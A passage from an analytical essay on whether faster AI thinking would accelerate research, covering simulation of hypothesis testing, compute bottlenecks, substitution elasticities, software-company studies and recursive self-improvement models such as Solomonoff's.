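If half of all hypotheses are useful, a researcher with $\beta=0.9$ is only 1.7 times as fast as one with $\beta=0.1$, because guessing works well too. If one in a hundred is useful, the better researcher is 8.3 times as fast. As the useful share $h$ approaches zero, this advantage approaches its upper limit of $\beta_{\text{high}}/\beta_{\text{low}}$, which is 9 here.

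Luuk then simulated whole research programmes. Each has 100 possible discoveries, and some can be tested only after others have succeeded. The value of one discovery can depend on which others the researcher has made, and in most scenarios the pool also contains many useless hypotheses. A test takes one unit of time in the digital cases and 100 in the physical ones. In the cases with approvals, ten important steps take much longer because somebody has to authorise them. These are the average times over 100 runs until no further progress was possible:

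| Scenario | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.9$ | Perfect choice | Gain from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in place, no added useless hypotheses | 22 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge in place, many useless hypotheses | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital research | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital research with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical research | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
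| Physical research with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

Luuk argues from this that intelligence brings a large advantage only where most hypotheses are useless, and that in physical research each test is slow in those same cases. A researcher can therefore be nearly nine times as fast as a rival and still take a long time.

Some of these numbers only reflect the model's assumptions. Perfect choice takes about 95 times as long in the physical case as in the digital one chiefly because Luuk made each physical test 100 times as slow. The cap of 9 follows from setting $\beta$ at 0.1 and 0.9, values not based on measurements of real scientists. When Luuk compared $\beta=0.9$ with an almost random chooser, the gain in physical research rose to 82. The time units are also abstract, so 902 units would be 38 days if a physical test took 100 hours, or about two and a half years if it took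 100 days. Even 38 days is longer than the takeoffs Luuk is disputing, which last from minutes to a couple of weeks, but it is well under a year.

Approvals slow the stronger digital researcher by a factor of almost five, but the weaker one by a factor of only 1.6. The rest of the stronger researcher's work takes little time, so approvals make up most of its total, as Amdahl's law would predict.

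### Fewer tests, or cheaper ones

The whole model depends on the assumption that intelligence changes which hypothesis comes next, but never how many units a test takes or how many successful tests the work requires. Luuk calls the fixed number of units per test the model's "strongest structural commitment" and points out that a new experimental method needs testing too. That is true, but researchers only have to test the method once. Suppose a new instrument takes 200 units to develop and reduces each later test from 100 units to 10. Nine tests then take 290 units instead of 900, and 90 tests take 1,100 instead of 9,000. Luuk concedes that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that the simulation leaves this out.

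The number of rounds can fall as well. A chemist who knows that exactly one of 1,024 compounds is active would need about 512 rounds on average to find it by testing one compound at a time. But she could number the compounds from 0 to 1,023 in binary and prepare ten mixtures, one for each binary digit. Each mixture contains the compounds that have a 1 in that position. She tests all ten mixtures at once, and the results, read as 1 for positive and 0 for negative, give the active compound's number. This takes one round and doesn't require her to guess well. Real compounds may interfere with each other or become too dilute to detect, so the saving is usually smaller.

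Even a perfect chooser in the model has to confirm each discovery separately, whereas one well-designed experiment could confirm several. So Luuk can't conclude that the cap already covers richer experiments just because a perfect chooser wastes almost no tests. The model also runs tests one at a time. Luuk is right that parallel testing leaves the duration of each test unchanged, but the 902 units consist of about nine tests in a row. If the longest chain of dependent discoveries had only three links, a laboratory with enough equipment could finish in about 300 units.

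Simulation could save more than either. It replaces a physical test with a digital one, which in Luuk's table cuts 902 units to 9.4. How much testing it can replace depends on what people already know. Engineers can design a large bridge mostly by calculation because they understand the relevant physics. A simulated cell is only as accurate as the measurements it is based on and, as Kelly points out, still has to be checked against real cells.

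So the model gives a reason to doubt that better guesses alone would make physical research instant. It does not set a minimum time for a researcher who can redesign the experiments, and it is not meant to rule out rapid progress in purely digital work, which Luuk accepts as an exception. Much of AI research is digital, and its longest waits are often for training runs. How much those runs slow the research depends on the supply of computing power.

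### What faster coding did to software companies

Software development provides data on what happens when one stage of a process speeds up, although its slow steps involve people more than cells or colliders. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studies a company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double each engineer's output within a year. The measure of output was merged pull requests, which are packages of code changes that colleagues normally review before adding them to the product. The data covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

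The developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare each one's monthly output before and after. They subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI and kept growing with practice. The company reached its target only in the tenth month, by which time it labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase, and the added pull requests were larger than before, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. But the developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The company also paid for unlimited use of the tools, so He and colleagues regard its gains as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

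The gains look smaller when researchers measure what happens after the code is written. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing those who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not. Autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents raised commits by a cumulative 40%, 140% and 180%. According to MIT Sloan, this led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Quartz (2026), reporting on the paper's May version, put the rise in releases at 20%. In four app marketplaces, the researchers found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

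If writing code became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, Amdahl's law implies that about 36% of the time originally went into writing code. Even instant coding would then raise the number of releases by only 56%. This estimate is rough, because developers may write more code without wanting to release more often.

Demirer and colleagues express the same result as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value this far below 1 means that AI replaces human effort poorly. In the formula economists usually use, with equal weight on AI effort $A$ and human effort $H$, output is

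$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The exponent is $(0.25-1)/0.25=-3$. If both inputs start at 1, so does output. Doubling $A$ alone raises output by 21%, and making it infinite raises output by only 26%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but under this formula, a fixed amount of human effort limits output no matter how much AI is added.

### When the bottleneck itself changes

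That conclusion assumes that people keep doing the same steps. Once thinking is fast, they have a strong reason to change them. In the 100-day project from the start of this section, making the thinking ten times faster again would cut the remaining 10.9 days to 10.1, but halving the waiting would cut them to 5.9. A laboratory with fast AI would therefore put much of its effort into reducing the waiting.

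The company in He and colleagues' study had already begun to do so. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and within months of the announcement, automated reviews covered more pull requests than human reviews did. The people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment. Developers reversed or repaired changes no more often than before, which suggests that quality held up, though these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed yet.

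AI developers seem to be moving the same way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces. The rate for those with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before agents came into use, to below 30%. This group therefore already had less review than others before it could use agents.

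Human review is a bottleneck that an organisation can choose to remove, unlike the time a cell takes to grow. But removing it lets through any mistakes it would have caught. If an automated reviewer takes over and accepts more bad changes than a person would, the laboratory will move faster but build on more mistakes.

Listing the steps that have to follow one another in a project, and asking what could change each of them, helps to estimate how much fast thinking would shorten it. An AI research project might need 40 days of planning and programming, 10 days of reviews and approvals, and 50 days of training and testing models. Thinking 100 times as fast reduces the 40 days to less than half a day and the total to 60.4, a speedup of about 1.7. If the laboratory also automates the reviews at the same speed, the total falls to 50.5 days and the speedup is about 2. A much larger speedup requires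 changing the experiments. If experiments on smaller models can settle most of the questions and cut the 50 days to 10, the project takes 10.5 days, about 9.5 times as fast as the original. Most of that gain depends on whether results from small experiments reliably hold for large models, and on how many chips the laboratory has for running the experiments.

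## Testing whether computing power limits AI research

AI research is the field that matters most for the argument from speed, and it avoids most of the physical delays that Kelly and Amodei describe because nearly all of its experiments run on computers. But those experiments need computing power (compute), and a laboratory has a limited number of chips. If useful experiments already keep all of the chips busy, researchers who think a thousand times as fast may mainly add to the experiments waiting to run.

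### Where the chips go

A company such as OpenAI uses some of its chips to serve customers and the rest for research and development. Only a small part of this research compute goes to training the models it releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with about 10% going to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public, the estimates for final training runs are about 23% and 12%. All three estimates have wide margins of error. They also measure spending rather than computation, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs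 do, so final runs may account for a larger share of the computation.

AI systems that do research need chips too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, but it could now be large enough for the agents to compete with experiments for compute.

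Making each AI researcher think faster leaves the laboratory with fewer chips for experiments. In the hardware model of Davies and colleagues, a thousand AI researchers working at 28 tokens a second each would together use a twelfth of a 128-chip system. At top speed, each would need a whole system, for a total of 128,000 chips.

Better software can free some chips for research. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* reports savings in the models, in how the company runs them and in the software around them. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips, with 50,000 serving customers and 25,000 running experiments. If it halves the computation per answer and demand stays the same, it can double its experiments without buying more chips. The next halving frees only 12,500 chips and the one after that 6,250, so these savings can never free more than the 50,000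 chips that originally served customers.

### How well thinking replaces chips

The formula for AI and human effort in the previous section was one case of a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution. Its general form is

$$Y=\left(aK^{\rho}+(1-a)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of progress in AI software, $K$ is the compute available for experiments and $L$ is the amount of research thinking, all set to 1 at the start. The weight $a$ reflects how much compute matters at that point. The elasticity of substitution is $\sigma=1/(1-\rho)$, so a higher $\rho$ means thinking replaces compute more easily.

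Suppose that $a=0.5$, the number of chips stays fixed, and AI multiplies research thinking by 1,000. With $\rho=-1$, thinking replaces compute poorly:

$$Y=\frac{1}{0.5+0.5/1000}\approx 1.998$$

With $\rho=0.5$, it replaces compute well:

$$Y=\left(0.5+0.5\sqrt{1000}\right)^2\approx 266$$

The same increase in thinking makes research either twice as fast or more than 250 times as fast. When $\rho$ is below zero, progress cannot exceed $a^{1/\rho}$, however much thinking the laboratory adds.

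The weight $a$ also matters. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that a leading laboratory spends about two thirds of its research budget on compute and one third on people. If the laboratory spends efficiently, $a$ at the starting point equals compute's share of spending, so it would be about 0.67.

| $\rho$ | $\sigma$ | Pace with 1,000 times the thinking, $a=0.5$ | Ceiling, $a=0.5$ | Ceiling, $a=0.67$ |
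|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 266 | none | none |

The row for $\rho=0$ is the borderline case, which economists call Cobb–Douglas. Research speed has no ceiling here, but it rises much less than in proportion to the amount of thinking. With two thirds of the weight on compute, a thousandfold increase in thinking would make research only ten times as fast.

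### What the laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate $\sigma$ for AI research. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, compute and the price of renting chips. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of people and compute for the research it wanted to do. In that case,

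$$\ln\frac{K}{L}=\sigma\ln\frac{w}{r}+\text{constant}$$

where $w$ is the wage and $r$ the price of compute. If compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages and a laboratory responds by doubling its compute per employee, $\sigma$ is 1. If it quadruples its compute per employee, $\sigma$ is 2.

As the price of compute fell sharply over those years, the companies bought so much more of it that Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ at 2.58. If this estimate is right, thinking substitutes well for compute, and fast AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips.

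In their second estimate, they assume that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. The input that matters is then the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, which depends on its research compute divided by the compute of its largest training runs. This gives a $\sigma$ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A $\sigma$ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

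The two estimates conflict because the research input is compute in one and near-frontier experiments in the other. Suppose wages and staff stay the same, the price of compute halves, and a laboratory buys four times as much for research. If the input is compute, its price halved and its quantity quadrupled, so $\sigma$ is 2. Now suppose the laboratory's largest model also takes four times as much compute to train, and so does each near-frontier experiment. The laboratory can run the same number of these experiments as before, but each costs twice as much. If the input is experiments, its price doubled and its quantity stayed the same, so $\sigma$ is 0.

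The data can't show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so the equation's nearly perfect fit to the data is partly automatic. Denain and Wu's later figures suggest that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on compute for other research as on compute for its final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

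The first estimate is also less certain than it looks. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe the second result as qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, where compute sets a ceiling. Its standard error is 0.10, so the true value could be on either side of 1.

### The case for a tight limit

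Much of the argument for a tight limit has come from current and former staff of Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Their argument concerns a software-only explosion, in which AI systems keep improving AI programs while the number of chips stays fixed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes at length an Epoch post which concedes that nobody has a good estimate of how well thinking replaces experiments in AI research. The post therefore uses an estimate from elsewhere in the economy, a study that put the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. With that value, the post argues, a software-only explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. In the formula above, 0.7 puts the ceiling at about five times today's pace with equal weights, and at less than three times if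 compute has two thirds of the weight.

Ege Erdil, whose formula for the speed of language models appeared earlier, and Tamay Besiroglu both used to forecast AI progress at Epoch. According to the description of their podcast interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they find an intelligence explosion implausible but expect the world economy eventually to double every year or two. Cunningham and colleagues cite Erdil, Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett for the possibility that a different shortage, of good training data, could hold back capabilities.

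A more direct reason to expect a limit is that testing whether an algorithm works at large scale requires a lot of compute, and some of the best algorithms show their full value only at that scale. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which saves proportionally more compute as training runs grow. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) summarizes research by a University of Chicago team as showing that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

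Other work that Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better pretraining algorithms save a factor of about 2.5 a year at frontier scale, but only about 1.5 at small scale. If so, part of what looks like progress in algorithms depends on having more chips each year. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version in which a model's capability is

$$C=\min(A,T)\times T$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ the training compute. Suppose both start at 100, so capability is 10,000. Raising $A$ to 1,000 without more compute changes nothing. Raising both to 1,000 multiplies capability by 100, even though the better algorithms were worthless until the chips arrived. Nobody claims that real systems are this extreme, but in a world like that, historical data would give algorithms credit for gains that AI researchers could not repeat with a fixed number of chips.

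### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, accepts that compute is the best objection to a software-only explosion. In the Forethought note, he mainly objects to applying estimates of $\sigma$ from factories to AI research. Most of these estimates cover short periods in which the ratio of workers to machines changes by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change the ratio of thinking to chips by factors of thousands. They also measure the effect of extra workers, not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to $\sigma=1$, perhaps because companies invent new ways of working that suit the new mix of workers and machines. Davidson expects fast AI researchers to reorganise their work in days or weeks. That may be optimistic, since they would still have to test whether a new way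 of doing research gives reliable results.

He also argues that research depends on the number of experiments rather than the number of chips, and that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. A laboratory that can run 100 experiments a month at a given level of capability can run 200 on the same chips once its algorithms are twice as efficient. Thinking and experiments then grow together, so the formula's ceiling, which assumes that one input stays fixed, no longer applies. A sceptic can answer that near-frontier experiments will still need as much computing power. If a useful test requires 1% of the laboratory's chips for a month, the laboratory can run only 100 of them a month, however good its algorithms are.

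Davidson replies that if the number of near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed over the past decade. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the world could run considerably fewer of these experiments, yet he sees no sign that progress slowed. This is a good argument against the claim that the number of such experiments determines how fast algorithms improve. It works less well against Josephson's point, because the largest experiments kept growing throughout the decade, whereas in a software-only explosion they would stop growing.

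Davidson also argues that the ceilings are too low to believe. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a laboratory were as good as its best one. The median guess was six times. If that is right, then with $\rho=-0.4$ and equal weights, raising everyone to the level of the best human researcher would already reach the ceiling, and smarter or faster researchers could add nothing. Davidson thinks researchers with unlimited thinking could achieve much more, by running smaller experiments, designing them better, stopping failures early and optimising every layer of the software. But eight guesses about a hypothetical laboratory are weak evidence, and they concern better researchers rather than faster ones.

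He concludes that $\rho$ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would probably not stop an explosion in its early stages. This conclusion depends on his assumption that $a$ is 0.5, which he regards as less important. At $\rho=-0.2$, research could reach at most 32 times today's pace if $a$ is 0.5, but less than eight times if $a$ is two thirds, which is Ho and Whitfill's value. Even if $a$ is 0.5, a thousandfold increase in thinking would raise the pace to 10 times today's at $\rho=-0.2$ and 32 times at $\rho=0$, a large difference when predicting whether a takeoff would last months or years.

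Davidson is not confident either. He puts the chance of a very large explosion, meaning software gains equivalent to at least 100,000 times as much training compute within a year, at 10–40%. Many sceptics could accept that estimate, and he says it's hard to know whether he and Epoch disagree about the overall outlook.

### Telling the two inputs apart

The newest work has not settled the value of $\sigma$. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), published in October, models only how AI thinking replaces human thinking and leaves experimental compute to future research.

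It is hard to tell from past progress how much improvement came from hardware and how much from research staff, because both grew together. One forum post, *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 to 4 a year while a company's hardware grows by a factor of 4. After allowing for people getting in one another's way, it treats the growth in staff as if the same employees worked 1.6 times as fast each year. These annual totals would be the same whether hardware or staff drove nearly all of the improvement. Fast AI researchers could add a great deal if staff drove it, but little without more hardware if hardware did.

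The first reports on agents in research have the same problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's own systems contribute to its work. According to The Rundown AI, it shows that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. But OpenAI also had more compute by then, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from the agents. The company could make this clearer by publishing the same figure per unit of compute, along with how much each experiment contributed.

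How laboratories divide their chips may eventually help show whether computing power limits AI research. Suppose a laboratory splits a fixed number of chips between experiments and AI researchers, with equal weights, and the AI researchers become able to do 100 times as much thinking per chip. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the best share of chips for AI researchers drops from 50% to about 9%, because a small number of them can plan all the experiments that the other chips can run. If $\sigma$ is 2, their best share rises to 99%. The 100-fold rise at OpenAI doesn't distinguish between these cases, because the agents had only just become good enough to take over work from people, and their share would have risen from almost nothing in either case.

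Experiments inside AI laboratories would give better evidence. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much they discover. They also suggest testing how often algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones, although the final test needs as much compute as training a frontier model. Cunningham and colleagues would randomly vary both labour and compute, perhaps using AI labour to save money. Their cheapest suggestion is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

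Doubling may be too small a change to be useful, though. Suppose that compute has two thirds of the weight, and compare a laboratory that faces a low ceiling with one that faces none:

| Change | Pace if $\rho=-1$ | Pace if $\rho=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the compute | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| Twice the research thinking | 1.20 | 1.26 |
| 10 times the research thinking | 1.43 | 2.15 |
| 100 times the research thinking | 1.49 | 4.64 |

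No manager could reliably distinguish a 20% gain from a 26% gain, but with 100 times the thinking, one laboratory is three times as fast as the other. Laboratories could never test such a large increase with people, but they can with AI agents by giving one team a hundred times as many agents as another, giving both teams the same number of chips for experiments, and comparing what they discover.

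## Working out whether faster research feeds on itself

AI that improves AI forms a positive feedback loop, but Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* points out that such loops lead to accelerating growth only under certain conditions. A savings account, for example, earns interest on past interest but still grows by the same percentage every year. The argument from speed works only if each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner, even though researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first.

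### Solomonoff's equations

An early attempt at the mathematics came from Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. He imagined a community of computer scientists that keeps adding machines as capable as its human members. Let $c$ be the size of the community, people and machines together, and $x$ the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. If the community spends money on new machines at a constant rate $R$, then

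$$\frac{dc}{dt}=Rx,\qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt}=Ac$$

In the first equation, the community grows faster as machines get cheaper, and in the second, machines get cheaper faster as the community grows. Solomonoff set $A$ to $(\ln 2)/4$, or about 0.173, so that a community of constant size halves the cost of computing every four years, and one twice as large halves it every two years.

Dividing one equation by the other gives $dc/dx=R/(Ac)$, and integrating that gives $A(c^2-1)/2=R(x-1)$. Substituting for $Rx$ in the first equation leaves

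$$\frac{dc}{dt}=R+\frac{A(c^2-1)}{2}$$

In exponential growth, the rate of increase is proportional to $c$. Here it is eventually proportional to $c^2$, and for any positive $R$ the community becomes infinite at a finite date. The times that Solomonoff printed are each about a tenth of a year longer than direct integration gives:

| Spending rate $R$ | Years to infinity, as printed | By direct integration |
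|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.0 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.4 |

The middle row was his forecast. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Matching the world's computer scientists would take 10,000 such machines, which would cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring that down to $100 million, and spending $10 million a year from then on makes $R$ equal to 0.1. The community then takes 5.3 years to double and 9.8 years to grow tenfold, but only about one more year to reach a hundred times its original size.

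Solomonoff warned that an infinity in a scientific equation usually means the equation is no longer valid. His equation depended on computing costs continuing to fall exponentially, which had so far required radically new technologies such as transistors and integrated circuits. He still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

The weak point is that Solomonoff kept $A$ constant. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) cites a review of the semiconductor industry between 1971 and 2014. Chip capacity kept doubling about every two years, but research productivity fell 18-fold, so keeping that pace took about 18 times the effort. Under Solomonoff's second equation, that increase in effort should have made progress 18 times as fast.

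### Adding diminishing returns

Later models use the returns parameter $r$, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Software efficiency is how much an AI developer gets out of a given amount of computing power, and cumulative research input is all the relevant research anyone has done so far. If $r$ is 2, doubling cumulative research input makes the software four times as efficient.

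Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that software twice as efficient does twice as much research per month. Suppose also that there is no penalty for working in parallel. With $S$ for software efficiency and $I$ for cumulative input,

$$S=I^{\,r},\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=kS$$

To double $S$, the researchers have to multiply $I$ by $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling therefore requires $2^{1/r}$ times as much new research as the one before. But they now work twice as fast, so each doubling takes

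$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{1/r-1}$$

times as long as the last.

With $r=2$, each doubling requires 1.41 times as much research as the last and takes 0.71 times as long. If the first takes six months, the next two take 4.2 and 3.0 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into $6/(1-0.707)$, or about 20 months. With $r=1$, each doubling requires twice as much research as the last, but research is also twice as fast, so every doubling takes six months. With $r=0.5$, each doubling requires four times as much research as the last and takes twice as long.

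Six months was roughly the doubling time of AI software efficiency in early 2025, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. The table shows how many months ten doublings take, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient:

| $r$ | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Months for ten doublings if the first takes six | If the first takes one |
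|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 6,138 | 1,023 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 148 | 25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 60 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 38 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 20 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Infinite | 0.50 | 12 | 2.0 |

In Yudkowsky's 1996 series, each doubling takes half as long as the last, which corresponds to the bottom row. That requires the hundredth doubling to take no more research than the first. With $r=2$ and the same initial two-year doubling, the series would reach infinity after 6.8 years instead of four.

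The last column matters because the first automated researchers might be so numerous that progress would jump before any feedback took effect. Forethought calculates that the chips needed to train a frontier model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and many millions within a few years. It roughly estimates that the doubling time might fall to a month or two. But the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's thought, so 10 million copies might do the work of only a few thousand people.

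If the first doubling took a month, software would improve a thousandfold in ten months even with $r=1$, where every doubling takes the same time. With $r=0.8$, doublings would slow from the start, but there would still be more than six in the first year. So $r$ determines whether research speeds up by feeding on itself, but a takeoff could be fast even if it doesn't.

### Running more copies or faster ones

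Doubling a research staff rarely doubles its output, because researchers duplicate work and wait for one another's results. In a growth model by the economist Charles Jones, which Cunningham and colleagues adapt to AI, the amount of research $L$ researchers do is proportional to $L^{\lambda}$. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, then 100 times as many researchers do ten times as much research.

Serial speed avoids this penalty because nobody has to divide the work differently. If the same team thinks 100 times as fast and nothing makes it wait, it does the same work in a hundredth of the time.

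The difference between extra copies and extra speed can decide whether the loop accelerates. Estimates of $r$ usually come from periods when research staffs were growing, so they already include the penalty. Suppose these data give $r=1$, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Doubling the staff then adds 41% to its effective research. That is just enough to keep progress steady, so each doubling of efficiency must require 41% more research than the last. An AI laboratory that uses better software to run twice as many copies gets that 41%, and its progress stays steady. If it makes its existing researchers twice as fast instead, it gets 100% more research, each doubling takes only 0.71 times as long as the one before, and progress becomes explosive.

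Running copies faster means running fewer of them, however. In the hardware model of Davies and colleagues, 128 chips can run either one copy at 776 tokens a second or about 12,000 copies at 28 tokens a second each. With $\lambda=0.5$, the 12,000 copies contribute as much as 110 would without a penalty for working in parallel, equivalent to about 3,100 tokens a second. That is four times the contribution of the single fast copy, which contributes more only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.35. A laboratory would presumably choose something in between.

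Solomonoff suspected that the penalty might reverse within a single large machine. In an afterthought to his article, he argued that scientists communicate mostly through speech, which carries little information, whereas all parts of one machine could access one another quickly and in full detail. He concluded that a machine with $n$ times the capacity would produce much more than $n$ times the scientific output. Today's AI agents mostly exchange text and files, so they communicate more like his scientists than like the parts of one machine.

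### Estimating the returns

To estimate $r$, researchers divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought does this for computer algorithms in general as a simple example. The median class of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while employment and degrees in computing grew by about 7% a year, which makes $r$ about 4. Forethought calls the assumptions questionable.

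Forethought estimates a range of 1 to 4 for AI software, then lowers it to between 0.5 and 2 because the number of chips would not grow during a software-only explosion as it did in the past. The lower range includes both runaway growth and doublings that take twice as long each time. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of Epoch AI (2024) also found values on both sides of 1, with about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision.

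Ignoring the growth in chips can make $r$ look too high. Suppose AI software became four times as efficient in a year while the number of researchers doubled. Efficiency doubled twice and staff once, so $r$ appears to be 2. But if computing power has two thirds of the weight in research and grew fourfold, total input doubled 1.67 times and $r$ drops to 1.2. Researchers may also have been finding the easy improvements at each new scale of computing, and with a fixed number of chips they would run out of new scales.

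Other errors make estimates of $r$ too low. Most studies measure how much less computing power a model needs to match an older one, which leaves out abilities that no older model had. Forethought thinks that counting those abilities could double the estimate, and that improvements made after a model's main training could raise it by up to another factor of two. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that there isn't enough evidence to forecast automated AI research. It adds that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

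### How long one round takes

The equations treat improvement as continuous, but an AI laboratory usually has to train a new model before it can benefit from better methods. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore separates three quantities: how much a stronger AI system helps research, how quickly further improvements get harder, and how long an improvement takes to increase research ability.

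Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the last of these the generation time. He finds that growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero, and that this is harder than recent economic models suggest. He also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity by a fixed date.

Suppose that training a new model always takes three months. The first generation doubles software efficiency, the second multiplies it by four, the third by eight and the fourth by 16. After a year, the software is $2\times4\times8\times16=1{,}024$ times as efficient. Each generation brings a larger gain, but only four fit into a year, so efficiency never becomes infinite. Ord's result is strong evidence against a literal singularity, but much weaker evidence against a takeoff that lasts a year.

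Forethought expects the generation time to shrink. If researchers make training 30 times as efficient, they can use a factor of ten to train a larger model and the remaining factor of three to finish sooner, which cuts a two-month training run to 20 days. If every generation brought another 30-fold gain, the next runs would take about seven days and two days, and all the runs after the first would together take only a month. The generation time would then approach zero as rapidly as Ord requires, but only if the gains stayed that large. Researchers could also improve the software around a model, or fine-tune it, without training a new one from scratch.

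### How far the software would go

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) combined these uncertainties in a simulation that varied the initial speedup from automation, the value of $r$ and the distance to the limits of software improvement. They estimated a chance of about 60% that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and a chance of about 20% that it would compress more than ten. The ranges they used for the inputs are largely their own judgements.

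Cunningham and colleagues relate software efficiency to capability using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. By their figures, ten doublings of efficiency, roughly a thousandfold gain, would add about 45 points if better algorithms raise the score as much as extra training compute does. That is nearly three times the 16-point gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and its Claude Opus 4.8. A gain that large within a year would be a huge change, but it would not make a system a thousand times as intelligent, and nobody knows which score, if any, would correspond to superintelligence.

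### The reasoning behind AI 2027

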